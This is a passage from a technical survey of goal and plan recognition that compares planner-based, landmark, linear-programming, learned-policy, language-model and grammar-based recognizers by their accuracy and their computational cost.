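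The error can be much larger. Masters and Sardina add an obstacle to the grid with destinations L, M and R, so that L has two shortest routes while R still has 3,003. Suppose the person has walked five cells straight ahead. One of the two routes to L begins that way, but only 252 (about 8%) of the routes to R do. If people choose evenly among shortest routes, the evidence favours L over R by about 6 to 1. The formula scores them equally, since $\Delta$ is zero for both.

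Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea (2016), in *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited*, instead add up the probabilities of many plans, as many as 1,000 in their tests. In the 2010 version, a single false sensor reading can give the true goal a probability of zero if no plan for that goal could include the reading. Their version adds a penalty for each observation that a plan leaves unexplained, and another for each observable step in the plan that is missing from the observations. This improved recognition in most of their test domains when the observations were unreliable. Rosa, Honorio and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Goal Recognition*, also sum over a sample of plans, but they use recognition to guide a planner's search, by estimating which partial plans most appear to be heading for the goal.

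Sohrabi's group samples plans by running the planner on a combined problem, in which reaching any candidate goal counts as success, so the number of planner runs need not grow with the number of goals. But each goal's probability comes from the sampled plans that reach it. With a million goals and a thousand plans, almost every goal has no such plan and so gets no probability.

### The 2010 experiments

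Ramírez and Geffner tested the probabilistic version in six domains, with between 2 and 20 candidate goals on average. The recognizer had to infer which word someone was spelling with blocks, where someone was taking keys on a grid with locked cells, where packages were going, which servers a hacker was attacking, what a student was doing on a campus, and whether someone in a kitchen was preparing breakfast, lunch or dinner. It received between 10% and 100% of the actions in a hidden plan. It needed two planner runs per goal, or 40 for a problem with 20 goals.

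They compared an optimal planner, which always finds a cheapest plan, with a faster planner that they ran in two ways. In "greedy" mode it stopped at the first plan it found, and in "anytime" mode it kept improving its plans until a time limit of 240 seconds per problem. Block Words, with 20 goals, was the slowest domain. Here "found" means that the hidden goal was among those ranked most likely, including ties:

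| Actions seen | Optimal: time | Found | Anytime: time | Found | Greedy: time | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,184 s | 100% | 228 s | 75% | 53 s | 0% |
| 30% | 1,269 s | 100% | 240 s | 100% | 53 s | 50% |
| 50% | 1,423 s | 100% | 242 s | 100% | 53 s | 54% |
| 70% | 1,788 s | 100% | 242 s | 100% | 53 s | 73% |
| 100% | 2,100 s | 100% | 242 s | 100% | 53 s | 73% |

The perfect scores are less impressive when there is little evidence, because an average of six goals tied for first place at 10%. The greedy planner makes errors because $\Delta$ is the difference between two plan costs, and a small mistake in either can change it a lot. If the true difference is zero but the planner's complying plan is two steps longer than necessary, the likelihood falls from 0.5 to 0.12 at $\beta = 1$. Greedy planning did much better elsewhere. In the kitchen domain, it found the hidden goal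 at least 88% of the time and took less than two seconds per problem, compared with up to 488 for the optimal planner.

### What happens with more goals

The number of planner runs is proportional to the number of candidate goals. That is harmless with three meals, but not in a combinatorial goal space. Later experiments give a realistic size for a moderately open task: the people in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* could see blocks that spelled up to 807 English words. A space of 30 items, each of which a person may or may not want, has $2^{30}$ goals, or about 1.07 billion. If the time per goal stays the same as in Block Words, the totals are:

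| Candidate goals | Greedy planner | Optimal planner |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53 seconds | 20 to 35 minutes |
| 807 | 36 minutes | 13 to 24 hours |
| $2^{30}$ | 90 years | 2,000 to 3,600 years |

These times come from a server with two 2.33 GHz processors and 8 GB of memory, and both computers and planners have improved since 2010. A thousandfold speed-up would cut the time for the 807 words to about two seconds with the greedy planner, and to between 48 and 85 seconds with the optimal one. The billion goals would still take the greedy planner 33 days, and ten more optional items would cancel the speed-up. The estimate is also low in one respect, because Ramírez and Geffner used six blocks, while spelling hundreds of words takes about ten, and more blocks make each plan harder to find.

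The figures cover a single set of observations, but an assistant has to update its beliefs after every action. Pereira counts two planner runs per goal for each new observation in a recognizer modelled on the 2010 one. For 20 words and a plan of 11 actions, that makes 440 runs, or almost ten minutes at the greedy planner's 2010 speed. Computing the lowest plan costs in advance saves at least half of this. Later recognizers save more by checking for landmarks, the facts or actions that every plan for a goal must include, or by strictly limiting the planner's search. These methods all reduce the computation needed to score a candidate, but if the recognizer scores every candidate, the total still grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

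### Tests built by a planner

No people took part in the 2010 experiments. In four of the six domains, the observed actions came from optimal plans, so the simulated person's behavior exactly matched the assumption behind cost-based recognition. The other two domains, campus and kitchen, were derived from existing plan libraries and used suboptimal plans.

Most later work has used these problems or variations on them, and Abdelwahed and colleagues identify a bias in all of them. The planners that generated the tests all rely on heuristic search, which favours some plans over others that are just as good. Someone laying a table might put out the plates first or the cutlery first, but if the planner that built the test always starts with the plates, a recognizer can score well without being tested on the other order.

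Abdelwahed's group used a planner that lists many plans for the same goal. In one example, where the goal was a tower that spells DRAW and there were three other candidate goals, they generated five plans and hid half of the actions in each. A leading landmark-based recognizer identified the goal from only one of the five. The usual scoring would treat these as five unrelated problems, which hides the fact that success depends on how the person carries out the task.

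The effect is largest when the recognizer has seen little. With every action visible, requiring the recognizer to find the goal from all five plans, rather than from only one of them, lowered its score by just two percentage points. With a tenth of the actions visible, 57% of the goals it picked were correct by the one-plan standard, compared with 13% by the five-plan standard. These results are for a landmark-based recognizer and don't measure the two-cost method directly. An exact $\Delta$ doesn't depend on which of several equal-cost plans the recognizer's planner returns, but it does depend on which actions the person takes. The 2010 tests contain too few alternative plans to show how much that matters.

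## Scoring each candidate goal more cheaply

A recognizer that plans for every candidate goal does its slowest computation while the person is acting. Several methods keep the list of candidates but do that computation in advance, or replace planning with a rougher calculation.

### Counting landmarks

Every plan for a goal must include its landmarks, so a recognizer can count how many it has seen. The simplest score, as Gusmão and colleagues define it, is the share of a goal's landmark actions that appear among the observations:

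$$\text{score}(G,O) = \frac{|\{l \in L(G) : l \in O\}|}{|L(G)|}$$

$L(G)$ is the set of landmarks for goal $G$. If the kettle is the only way to heat water for a drink, all four tea actions are landmarks for tea. Once the person puts the kettle on, tea and coffee each score 1/4, and pasta scores 0/5. When the person then takes out a tea bag and puts it in a mug, tea rises to 3/4 and coffee only to 2/4.

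The recognizer has to find the landmarks first, and finding all of them is PSPACE-complete, like planning itself. Pereira and colleagues use a fast algorithm that finds only some. It simplifies the domain so that actions never make a fact false, and works backwards from the goal. If every action that produces a cup of tea requires hot water, then hot water may be a landmark. The algorithm checks this by deleting every action that heats water and testing whether the goal is still reachable in the simplified domain. If it isn't, hot water is a landmark. The recognizer does this once per goal. Scoring then takes time proportional to the number of goals, times the landmarks per goal, times the observed actions.

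In an example from Pereira and colleagues, a person is spelling RED, BED or SAD. At the start, D sits on B, E sits on A, and R and S are on the table. The person lifts E off A and puts it on D, and the recognizer sees only these two actions. The landmarks are facts, or groups of facts that must be true at the same time. RED has ten landmarks, and six of them have been true at some point. The two actions made two of these true (holding E while D is clear, and E on D). The other four, such as R being clear, were true before the person moved, so RED started with a score of 40%.

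The same observations give different scores under three ways of counting:

| Way of counting | RED | BED | SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of landmarks achieved | 6/10 = 60% | 5/10 = 50% | 5/11 = 45% |
| Share for each part of the goal, then averaged | 67% | 54% | 58% |
| Share weighted by how few goals need the landmark | 58% | 42% | 44% |

In the last row, a landmark that all three words need, such as holding D, counts a third as much as one that only RED needs. RED scores highest in every row, but the runner-up changes. These scores aren't probabilities, since they don't add up to one and ignore the prior. A recognizer can also use them as a filter, keeping the goals within some margin of the top score and running a planner only on those. With a margin of ten percentage points, the first row would keep RED and BED.

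Landmarks have an order, so when the recognizer detects a late landmark, it can also count the ones that must have come before it, even if they weren't observed. But it doesn't count an action that is only one of several ways to make progress, so a short glimpse of behaviour may contain nothing it can count. The score also never falls, even when the person turns away from the goal.

Pereira and colleagues prove that the true goal always gets the highest score, possibly tied with others, if the observations include every action and no false ones. The proof assumes that no candidate goal contains another, so it doesn't apply to the breakfast tables. Suppose toast takes three actions, and someone who wants tea and toast makes the tea first. "Tea" then scores 4/4 and "tea and toast" 4/7. Once the toast is ready, both score 100%. If a person puts out all ten breakfast items, all 1,023 non-empty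 breakfasts tie. Averaging the scores of a goal's parts doesn't solve this. An average can't exceed its largest term, so some single-item breakfast will always come first or tie for first.

### Bounding plan costs with linear programs

Landmark counts don't measure the effort a person spends on actions a goal doesn't need. The planner-based methods measure that effort by comparing plan costs, and a linear program can estimate the same costs without finding a plan. A linear program minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly.

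Meneguzzi, Miotto and colleagues (2020), in *An LP-Based Approach for Goal Recognition as Planning*, use one variable $Y_a$ for the number of times a plan uses action $a$. For each goal, they solve

$$\text{minimise } \sum_a \text{cost}(a)\,Y_a \quad \text{subject to } Y_a \ge k_a \text{ for every observed action}$$

where $k_a$ is the number of times the recognizer saw $a$. Further constraints express conditions that every plan for the goal meets, for example that at least one of a certain group of actions must occur. They then solve the program again without the observations and take the difference as the estimated extra cost.

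For pasta, the constraints require each of the five actions once, so the minimum is 5. Seeing the kettle go on adds the constraint $Y_{\text{kettle}} \ge 1$, which raises the minimum to 6. For tea, the minimum is 4 with or without this constraint. The increases are therefore 1 for pasta and 0 for tea, the same as a planner would find.

Any real plan that includes the observed actions satisfies all the constraints, so the program's minimum is never higher than that plan's cost. It may be lower, because the program ignores the order of actions and allows fractions of an action. The difference between two such lower bounds can therefore be too high or too low, but it does distinguish a goal from a larger goal that contains it. For example, when the seven observed actions have made both tea and toast, the difference is 3 for tea alone and 0 for tea and toast.

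The 2020 paper also estimates what fraction of the actions the recognizer has missed. If the lowest bound for any goal is 10 actions and the recognizer has seen 4, the estimate is 60%, so the method keeps every goal whose bound is at most 1.6 times the lowest.

False observations need a different remedy. In *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024) let the program ignore a set share of the observations. In their example, two goals are each three actions away, and the recognizer receives eight observations, the last of them a sensor error. If the program has to fit all eight, the bounds are 13 for the true goal and 11 for the other, so the recognizer picks the wrong one. If it can ignore one observation, the bounds fall to 7 for the true goal and 9 for the other.

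They compared the method with planning and with landmarks in 12 domains, with between 6 and 20 candidates on average. The measure was agreement, the number of goals that appear in both the recognizer's answer and a reference answer, divided by the number that appear in either:

| Observed behaviour | Planner | Landmarks | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest plans | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Shortest plans with false observations | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
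| Longer plans | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Longer plans with false observations | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Landmarks did worst when few actions were observed, scoring 0.37 with a tenth of the actions from shortest plans, against 0.71 for both other methods. The planner did badly with false observations because it tried to fit every observation. The linear program had some advantage here because the researchers allowed it to ignore 20% of the observations, about the rate at which they had added false ones. But in Blocks World, which had the longest list of candidates, the planner did best with longer plans and false observations, averaging 0.57 against 0.42 for the linear program and 0.29 for landmarks.

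The speed results are mixed too. The landmark times round to zero. In the paper's tables, the linear program is slower than the planner, taking 0.63 seconds compared with 0.2 to 0.4, although the text describes it as twice as fast. Solving the program takes only about 0.02 of the 0.63 seconds, and preparing it takes most of the rest.

### Learning how people pursue each goal

All of these methods compare behaviour with what a goal requires or with an efficient plan for reaching it. People also have habits. Suppose someone leaves home for either a grocery to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. The route to the grocery is the same length whether they go north or east first, but this person always goes north first, through a park. If they set off east, they are probably going to work, but a recognizer that uses only distances can't infer this.

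Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, use this example to motivate a recognizer that learns from demonstrations. For each candidate goal $g$, they train a policy $\pi_g$, which maps each situation to an action, to imitate someone pursuing that goal. The recognizer then scores the goal by how closely the policy's actions match the observed ones:

$$S_g = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert \pi_g(s_t) - a_t \rVert^2$$

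Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is what the person did, and $T$ is the number of steps. The inferred goal is the one whose score is closest to zero. This stage requires one quick calculation per policy and no planning.

The researchers tested three ways of training the policies by imitation. The simplest, behavioural cloning, treats each demonstrated action as the correct answer for its situation. They compared these methods with a recognizer that learns each goal by trial and error and so assumes efficient behaviour. On a grid version of the park example, with 20% to 40% of the route visible, all three imitation methods recognized the goal perfectly. The trial-and-error recognizer scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on the F1 measure, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The researchers generated the habitual routes themselves, so real habits may be harder to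 learn.

Cloning's advantage over the comparison depended on how the simulated agents behaved. When they made needless turns, cloning scored 0.84 and the comparison 0.57, with six possible goals and 30% of the route visible. When they took shortest routes, cloning did worse than the comparison in every setting. More goals also made the task harder. With needless turns and 10% of the route visible, cloning's score fell from 0.80 with two goals to 0.42 with six, the largest number tested.

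Cloning took about five seconds of training per goal, compared with about 300 for trial and error, but it also needed seven demonstrations per goal. The demonstrations are the bigger problem for a household robot, because collecting seven for each of the 1,024 breakfast tables would take more than 19 years at one demonstration each morning.

### When the list of goals changes

A recognizer with one policy per goal needs new training whenever a goal is added, such as a new recipe in the cookbook. *ODGR* (Shamir, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) defines online dynamic goal recognition to cover such cases, where the possible states and actions stay the same but the set of candidate goals changes from one problem to the next. In their example, an observer first infers which town in Massachusetts a conference visitor is heading for, then which attraction in Amherst, then which exhibit in a museum.

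A goal recognizer spends time on three tasks: learning the domain, adapting to a new set of goals, and inferring a goal from observations. Planning for each candidate goal leaves most of the computation for inference, when the person is waiting. Training a policy for each goal moves most of it to adaptation. An assistant whose list of goals changes often would do better to do most of the computation while learning the domain.

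*GRAML* (Shamir and Mirsky, 2025) does this by learning a measure of similarity between sequences of behaviour. During domain learning, it generates pairs of sequences and trains a neural network that turns each sequence into a list of numbers. The network learns to produce lists that are close together if the two sequences lead to the same goal and far apart if they don't. The distance $d$ between two sequences is the sum of the absolute differences between their corresponding numbers. Their similarity is $e^{-d}$, which is 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 as $d$ grows.

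To add a goal, the recognizer needs only one example of someone pursuing it. Suppose the observed actions are at a distance of 0.5 from the tea example and 2 from the pasta example. The similarities are then 0.61 and 0.14, and the recognizer chooses tea.

GRAML adapted to new goals much faster than methods that train on each new set. Those methods exceeded a two-hour limit, and one took ten hours for five goals in a car-parking task. GRAML needed no time to adapt when given an expert's example. When it had to generate its own examples, it took 36 seconds for parking and 87 seconds for a robot arm. In the parking task, it was right 89% of the time with the full sequence visible, compared with 71% for a method that had learned one general policy in advance. On grid mazes, GRAML was less accurate than a recognizer trained on the actual goals, at 82% compared with 90%.

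Every goal in these tests was a place to reach, and no problem had more than nine goals. Accuracy in the parking task fell as the number of active goals rose. Shamir and Mirsky also warn that the network may fail on goals in regions that its training sequences never visited. They discuss an alternative, GRNet (Chiari and colleagues, 2023), which trains one network on many solved problems from a domain. That network then accepts any set of goals without further training, but it needs a complete list of the domain's facts.

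### Asking a language model

A large language model has been trained on a lot of text about how people do things, so it might recognize goals without any examples. In May 2026, Gusmão and colleagues compared four of these models against landmark scoring. They prompted each model with the planning domain, the initial state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, and asked it to score every candidate, list those tied for the highest score, and then explain its reasoning.

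The test used four domains. In Blocks World, someone stacks blocks; in Campus, a student goes about activities; in Driverlog, drivers deliver packages by truck; and in Dock-Worker Robots, robots move containers. An answer counted as accurate if the true goal was among those the recognizer returned. These are the averages over all problems, with the number of goals returned in brackets:

| Actions seen | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
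|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8% (1.3) | 67.3% (4.9) | 47.3% (4.6) | 44.3% (4.1) |
| 30% | 59.4% (1.2) | 68.5% (3.5) | 37.1% (2.0) | 31.9% (2.2) |
| 50% | 69.0% (1.1) | 76.7% (2.7) | 45.5% (1.7) | 36.4% (2.0) |
| 70% | 87.4% (1.1) | 85.5% (2.0) | 55.0% (1.4) | 37.5% |
| 100% | 98.8% (1.2) | 96.9% (1.3) | 78.5% (1.3) | 44.8% (1.8) |

The fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, often returned no goal at all and reached only 24.5% with every action visible.

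With 10% of the actions visible, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, led, but partly because it named more goals. A robot that has to fetch one item needs a single answer, and if it picked at random from the goals returned, it would be right 39% of the time with landmarks and 28% with GPT-OSS. With half of the actions visible, the figures are 64% and 54%. GPT-OSS is ahead only when all the actions are visible, at 94% to 89%.

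More than half of the problems came from Blocks World, so the averages hide large differences between domains. Each cell here gives the accuracy with 10% and then 100% of the actions visible:

| Domain | Average candidates | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 20.3 | 44%, 100% | 63%, 99% | 53%, 77% | 44%, 41% |
| Campus | 2.0 | 87%, 100% | 93%, 87% | 93%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
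| Driverlog | 7.1 | 45%, 100% | 65%, 100% | 44%, 96% | 45%, 46% |
| Dock-Worker Robots | 7.3 | 38%, 93% | 74%, 93% | 25%, 54% | 36%, 25% |

Plans in the last domain average 52 actions. With all of them visible, GPT-4o named 1.9 of the 7.3 candidates and was right 25% of the time, about what random choice would achieve. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relies on prior knowledge of a domain and doesn't use the added evidence, which is a little too strong for the results as a whole. With more evidence, GPT-4o's accuracy stayed flat, but it returned fewer goals, so the chance that a random pick from its answer was right doubled from 16% to 32%.

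The models' explanations contain several kinds of mistake. GPT-4o contradicted its own scores. In one case it wrote that no candidate mentioned a certain block, when several did, and in another it justified a wrong answer with two blocks that nobody had moved. GPT-5.4 tended to commit too early. In one case it narrowed the list to four candidates, including the right one, then chose a wrong one. GPT-OSS usually worked out which facts the observed actions had made true and counted how many each candidate shared, much like a crude landmark score. This failed when actions were missing and it mistook an intermediate state for the final one. All the models paid less attention to candidates in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o favoured the first one.

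These explanations are weak evidence of how the models reached their answers, because the models had to give their scores before explaining them. The prompt also didn't mention that actions might be missing. In one problem, GPT-OSS gave every candidate the same score and explained that the observed actions couldn't directly follow each other. Qwen sometimes called such a sequence impossible and stopped. A clearer prompt might have prevented some of these errors, and Gusmão and colleagues suggest asking for the reasoning before the scores.

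The amount of reasoning may also explain part of the gap between models. GPT-OSS produced roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, and GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200. The study doesn't state which reasoning setting GPT-5.4 used. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's frontier model at the time, but stronger models have appeared since, so its 78.5% is a poor guide to what current models can do.

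Landmark scoring took between 1.7 and 4.5 seconds per problem on average, depending on the domain and how much was visible. GPT-5.4 took between 7 and 18 seconds and cost about two cents. GPT-OSS took between 26 and 201 seconds on the researchers' own computer. For problems already written in a planning language, landmarks are faster and usually more precise. Language models would mainly be attractive where nobody has written such a description, a setting this study didn't test.

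### What a lower cost per goal buys

For a short list, these savings can make the difference between a usable assistant and one that always lags behind. A robot with 20 candidates can update its landmark scores after every action. For longer lists, the total still grows in proportion to the number of goals. The table below takes about 0.1 seconds per goal for landmarks, based on the Blocks World times, and assumes that a language model needs 30 tokens to read each candidate:

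| Method | Cost per goal | 807 words | $2^{30}$ sets of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 0.1 seconds | 81 seconds | 3.4 years |
| GRAIL with cloning | 5 seconds of training, 7 demonstrations | 67 minutes, 5,649 demonstrations | 170 years, 7.5 billion demonstrations |
| GRAML | 1 example | 807 examples | 1.1 billion examples |
| Language model | 30 tokens of prompt | 24,000 tokens | 32 billion tokens |

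GRAIL also has to store every policy, and the language model in this test had to write out each candidate again with its score. Filtering goals by landmarks before planning doesn't avoid the growth, because the filter itself has to score every goal. Adding one more optional item doubles every figure in the last column.

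## Probabilistic grammars of plans and goals

A recognizer that scores goals one at a time repeats a lot of work, because many plans share parts. For example, making tea, coffee or gravy includes boiling water. A grammar lets a designer describe each shared part once and reuse it.

Linguists use context-free grammars to describe sentences. Each rule replaces one symbol with a sequence of symbols, and applying rules until only words remain produces a sentence. In a grammar of plans, the symbols are goals and subgoals, and actions take the place of words. Parsing means working back from a sequence to the rules that could have produced it, so plan recognition becomes a kind of parsing. In a probabilistic context-free grammar, each rule also has a probability, and the probabilities of all the rules for one symbol add up to one. Here is a small example:

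| Symbol | Expands to | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Tea | 0.6 |
| Goal | Pasta | 0.4 |
| Tea | boil, steep | 1 |
| Pasta | boil, cook | 0.8 |
| Pasta | chop, boil, cook | 0.2 |

Suppose the person's first action is to boil water. The probability of wanting tea and starting this way is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. For pasta it is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, because one pasta cook in five chops vegetables first. The posterior for tea is 0.6/0.92, or about 0.65, which is also the probability that the next action is steeping. The calculation uses rule probabilities instead of plan costs and a rationality coefficient, and these probabilities can represent habits unrelated to efficiency.

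### How plans differ from sentences

A standard parser handles only complete sentences, so it would find no parse for "boil", which is an incomplete sequence in this grammar. The calculation above instead adds up the probabilities of every way the sequence could continue. An assistant always needs to do this because it has to help before the person has finished.

Missed actions cause a different error. If the robot enters the kitchen while the water is boiling, it can't tell whether the person has already chopped vegetables. Every plan for either goal includes boiling, so the posterior for tea goes back to 0.6.

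People also pursue several goals at once. *A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting* (Geib, Maraist and Goldman, 2008) gives the example of someone who is minding a child, doing laundry and cleaning the kitchen. It points out that speakers don't interleave their sentences like this, so language parsers don't need to separate them. Three errands of five steps each can be interleaved in 756,756 ways, even if the steps within each errand have a fixed order.

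Finally, a context-free rule puts its parts in a fixed order. If someone can lay ten items on a table in any order, the grammar needs a separate rule for each of the 3,628,800 orders.

### Rules that depend on the situation

What people do also depends on their surroundings. If there are vegetables on the counter, a pasta cook might chop them first 90% of the time instead of 20%. Boiling water first would then be much stronger evidence for tea, with a posterior of 0.6/0.64, or 0.94.

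Pynadath and Wellman (2000), in *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition*, make each rule's probability a function $p(q)$ of the current state $q$. The state includes both the world and the person's preferences and beliefs. For every state, the probabilities of the rules for a symbol must sum to one. Each action changes the state, which affects later choices.

They tested the idea on drivers on a three-lane highway. Their grammar has 14 plans (such as passing another car), 7 actions, 40 rules and 15 features of the state. Three of the features are hidden from the observer: the driver's preferred speed, intended exit and aggressiveness. The rules let a driver who has started to change lanes give up if the car in front moves away. The rules also give a driver who has reached the right exit a small probability of overtaking instead of exiting, in case the driver hasn't noticed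 the exit.

With finitely many states, an ordinary context-free grammar could express the same thing, but it would need a separate copy of each symbol for every pair of states in which that symbol's plan could start and end. A rule with $m$ parts involves $m+1$ states, counting the start, the end and the points in between. The grammar can therefore be larger by a factor of $|Q|^{m+1}$, where $|Q|$ is the number of states and $m$ is the length of the longest rule. The traffic model has about $6 \times 10^{14}$ states and rules of up to three parts, so the factor is about $10^{59}$.

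Pynadath and Wellman avoid this by considering only the states that fit the latest observations. Since the observer can see the cars, just 18 combinations of the driver's hidden features remain. A full update took one second of processor time on a Sun workstation. But the time grows with the square of the number of hidden combinations, so if the driver had ten more hidden yes-or-no preferences, an update would take 12 days.

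The method has two other limits that matter for an assistant. It requires the parts of each plan to come in a fixed order, and it can't use direct statements about plans. If a driver announces a lane change over the radio, the announcement links parts of the calculation that the fast algorithm has to keep separate. A cook telling the robot "I'm making pasta" would create the same problem.

### Several goals at once

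*A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 1999) starts from how people carry out plans. A person chooses a set of goals and a way to achieve each one. The actions in these plans that are ready to take at any moment form the pending set. When the person takes one of these actions, it leaves the set, and any actions it makes possible are added. Interleaving needs no special rules, because the pending set can contain steps from several plans, and steps with no fixed order can be pending together.

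One of their examples, moved here to the kitchen, shows how the inference works. Tea takes three actions (boil, steep, pour) and so does pasta (boil, cook, drain). One pot of boiling water serves both. The person adopts each goal with probability 0.5, independently of the other, and chooses at random among pending actions. The robot sees the water boil, and then sees the person put a tea bag in to steep:

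| Goals | Probability after boiling | Probability that steeping comes next | Probability after steeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea only | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Pasta only | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

After the person boils water, the probability that they want pasta, alone or with tea, is 2/3. After they steep the tea, that probability falls to 1/3, partly because someone who wanted both might have started cooking the pasta instead. The longer the person goes without cooking pasta, the less likely they are to want it. Goldman, Geib and Miller show this with a space station, where an operator might open a panel and start a generator to get more power or more oxygen. As the operator does other things without starting the oxygen generator, the probability of the oxygen goal falls from 0.64 to 0.48 and then to 0.31.

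The model also separates the person's actions from the assistant's. If the robot puts the tea bag in the water, that is not evidence of what the person wants, so the probability of each goal stays at 2/3. But pouring is now possible, and the robot expects it next with probability 0.5. A recognizer that treated its own help as evidence would become more confident in a guess each time it acted on that guess.

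### Counting explanations

PHATT, a recognizer by Geib and Goldman, applies this model by listing explanations. An explanation assigns every observed action to a place in one or more plans. The probability of an explanation $e$ together with the observations $O$ is

$$P(e, O) = \prod_i P(G_i) \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P(r_t)}{m_t}$$

where the $G_i$ are the goals in the explanation, $r_t$ is the rule that places the action at step $t$, and $m_t$ is the number of options the person had at that step. To find the probability of a goal, PHATT adds up the explanations that contain it and divides by the total for all explanations.

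The list can become very long because, for each new action, the recognizer has to copy every explanation once for each place the action could fit. If ten recipes begin with boiling water and the person boils water three times for three different dishes, there are already 1,000 explanations.

Geib and colleagues reduced the cost of the copying with a system called Yappr. PHATT copies whole plan trees, while Yappr keeps only the steps and subgoals that remain to be done, along with a log from which it can rebuild the trees. They compared the two on artificial libraries of 100 goals. The recognizers saw all nine actions of a single plan, with no errors, and these were the average times:

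| Order of the steps within each subplan | PHATT | Yappr |
|---|---|---|
| One step must come first | 19 ms | 7 ms |
| All steps have a fixed order | 41 ms | 7 ms |
| One step must come last | 193 ms | 20 ms |
| No fixed order | Did not finish in several minutes | 15.7 s |

Yappr considers as many explanations as PHATT but needs less computation for each. It still took almost 16 seconds to process nine actions toward a single goal when the plan had no fixed order. An assistant that updates after every action would fall behind on a task such as laying a table.

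Maraist, Geib and Goldman, in *On plan recognition and parsing*, report a different form of the same problem from using Yappr in a security system called SPDR. When several plans began with the same actions, Yappr had to maintain a separate explanation for each until something distinguished them, and it performed even worse when several such goals were active. The team rewrote the rules so that the shared actions came before the choice between plans. In the kitchen, this would mean one rule for boiling water followed by a choice among ten recipes. The rewriting helped, but it introduced artificial subgoals that made the system's intermediate conclusions hard for human monitors to understand.

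### Waiting for the head of a plan

Another way to limit the list is to delay guessing. In *Using Lexicalized Grammars and Headedness for Approximate Plan Recognition*, Geib borrows the idea of a head from linguistics, where a noun is the head of a noun phrase. The head of a plan is an action that carries the plan's structure. Geib's system, ELEXIR, does not consider a plan until it observes the plan's head.

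ELEXIR gives each action one or more categories. A simple category names what the action achieves. A category with a backslash, such as $X \backslash \{Y\}$, means that the action achieves $X$ if $Y$ has come before it. Suppose that $a$ is chopping vegetables, $b$ is boiling water, $c$ is cooking and $d$ is serving. Their categories are

$$a: A \qquad b: B \qquad c: G' \backslash \{A, B\} \qquad d: G \backslash \{G'\}$$

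so cooking needs both chopping and boiling beforehand, in either order, and produces a cooked dish, $G'$. Serving the dish produces dinner, $G$. When ELEXIR sees $a, b, c, d$, it finds five explanations:

| Explanation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $G$ | All four actions belong to one finished dinner |
| $G',\; G \backslash \{G'\}$ | Chopping, boiling and cooking belong together, but serving is for something else |
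| $A,\; G' \backslash \{A\},\; G \backslash \{G'\}$ | Only boiling and cooking belong together |
| $B,\; G' \backslash \{B\},\; G \backslash \{G'\}$ | Only chopping and cooking belong together |
| $A,\; B,\; G' \backslash \{A, B\},\; G \backslash \{G'\}$ | No two actions belong together |

Geib keeps the last four because an action might belong to a plan whose head hasn't appeared yet. For example, the chopped vegetables might be for a salad.

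A later version, in *Emperical Evaluation of Lexicalized Plan Recognition* (Geib, Petrick and Steedman, 2010), reduces the five explanations to two. It makes cooking the head of the whole dinner and accepts an action only if everything it needs has already happened. In one remaining explanation, the dinner is finished; in the other, it still needs serving, and the observed serving belongs to another plan. The stricter rule makes missed actions more damaging, because this version cannot fit the cooking into a plan if the robot didn't see the chopping.

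In a test with 20 goals, this version was given 18 actions from two interleaved plans and recognized both plans every time, usually in under a second. With 100 goals, it ran faster when the head came later in the plan. However, when each subplan had a fixed last step, it ran faster only if that step was the head. When the steps had no order, moving the head made no clear difference.

Late heads save time but delay recognition. In Geib's example, Leslie picks up a bag, picks up a gun and enters a bank. Threatening the teller is the head of the robbery plan, so until then ELEXIR's only explanation is that Leslie wanted to do three unrelated things. To address this, Geib adds a suspected goal and measures how much more probable the explanation becomes. If each of the three actions had a 1% chance of being an end in itself and robbery had a prior of 0.1%, the explanation's probability would rise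 from one in a million to one in a thousand. This works if somebody has already suggested robbery as a goal to test. A household robot has the same difficulty with dinner, because most of the useful help comes before the cooking starts.

With large grammars, even late commitment leaves too many explanations to list. In *Scaling up CCG-Based Plan Recognition via Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Kantharaju, Ontanon and Geib (2019) use Monte Carlo tree search to look for good explanations. The search tries sequences of choices about how to place each action, and returns more often to choices that have led to good results. On microRTS, a strategy game for testing AI systems, this method scaled better to large learned grammars than earlier methods of its type. But it may miss the right explanation because it doesn't examine all of them.

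### Who writes the rules

Pynadath and Wellman wrote their traffic grammar by hand, and early users of ELEXIR had to do the same. One can instead plan from a domain model, as Ramírez and Geffner do, or learn the rules from examples.

In *Fast Hierarchical Goal Schema Recognition*, Blaylock and Allen (2006) learned probabilities for a hierarchy of goals from 4,500 emergency management sessions and tested them on another 500, all generated by a planning program. Their recognizer keeps a probability for every possible subgoal at each level of the hierarchy, rather than listing explanations. It updates these probabilities after each action, starting at the lowest level. The time per action grows in proportion to the depth of the hierarchy and the square of the number of subgoals. With 28 subgoals and a depth of nine, each action takes a few thousand steps.

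The recognizer made a prediction only when it was at least 70% confident. Across all levels, 82% of its predictions were correct, and it predicted correctly at 52% of opportunities. It settled on the right top-level goal in every session, after about half of the actions on average. But there were only ten top-level goals, and the method assumes that people pursue them one after another.

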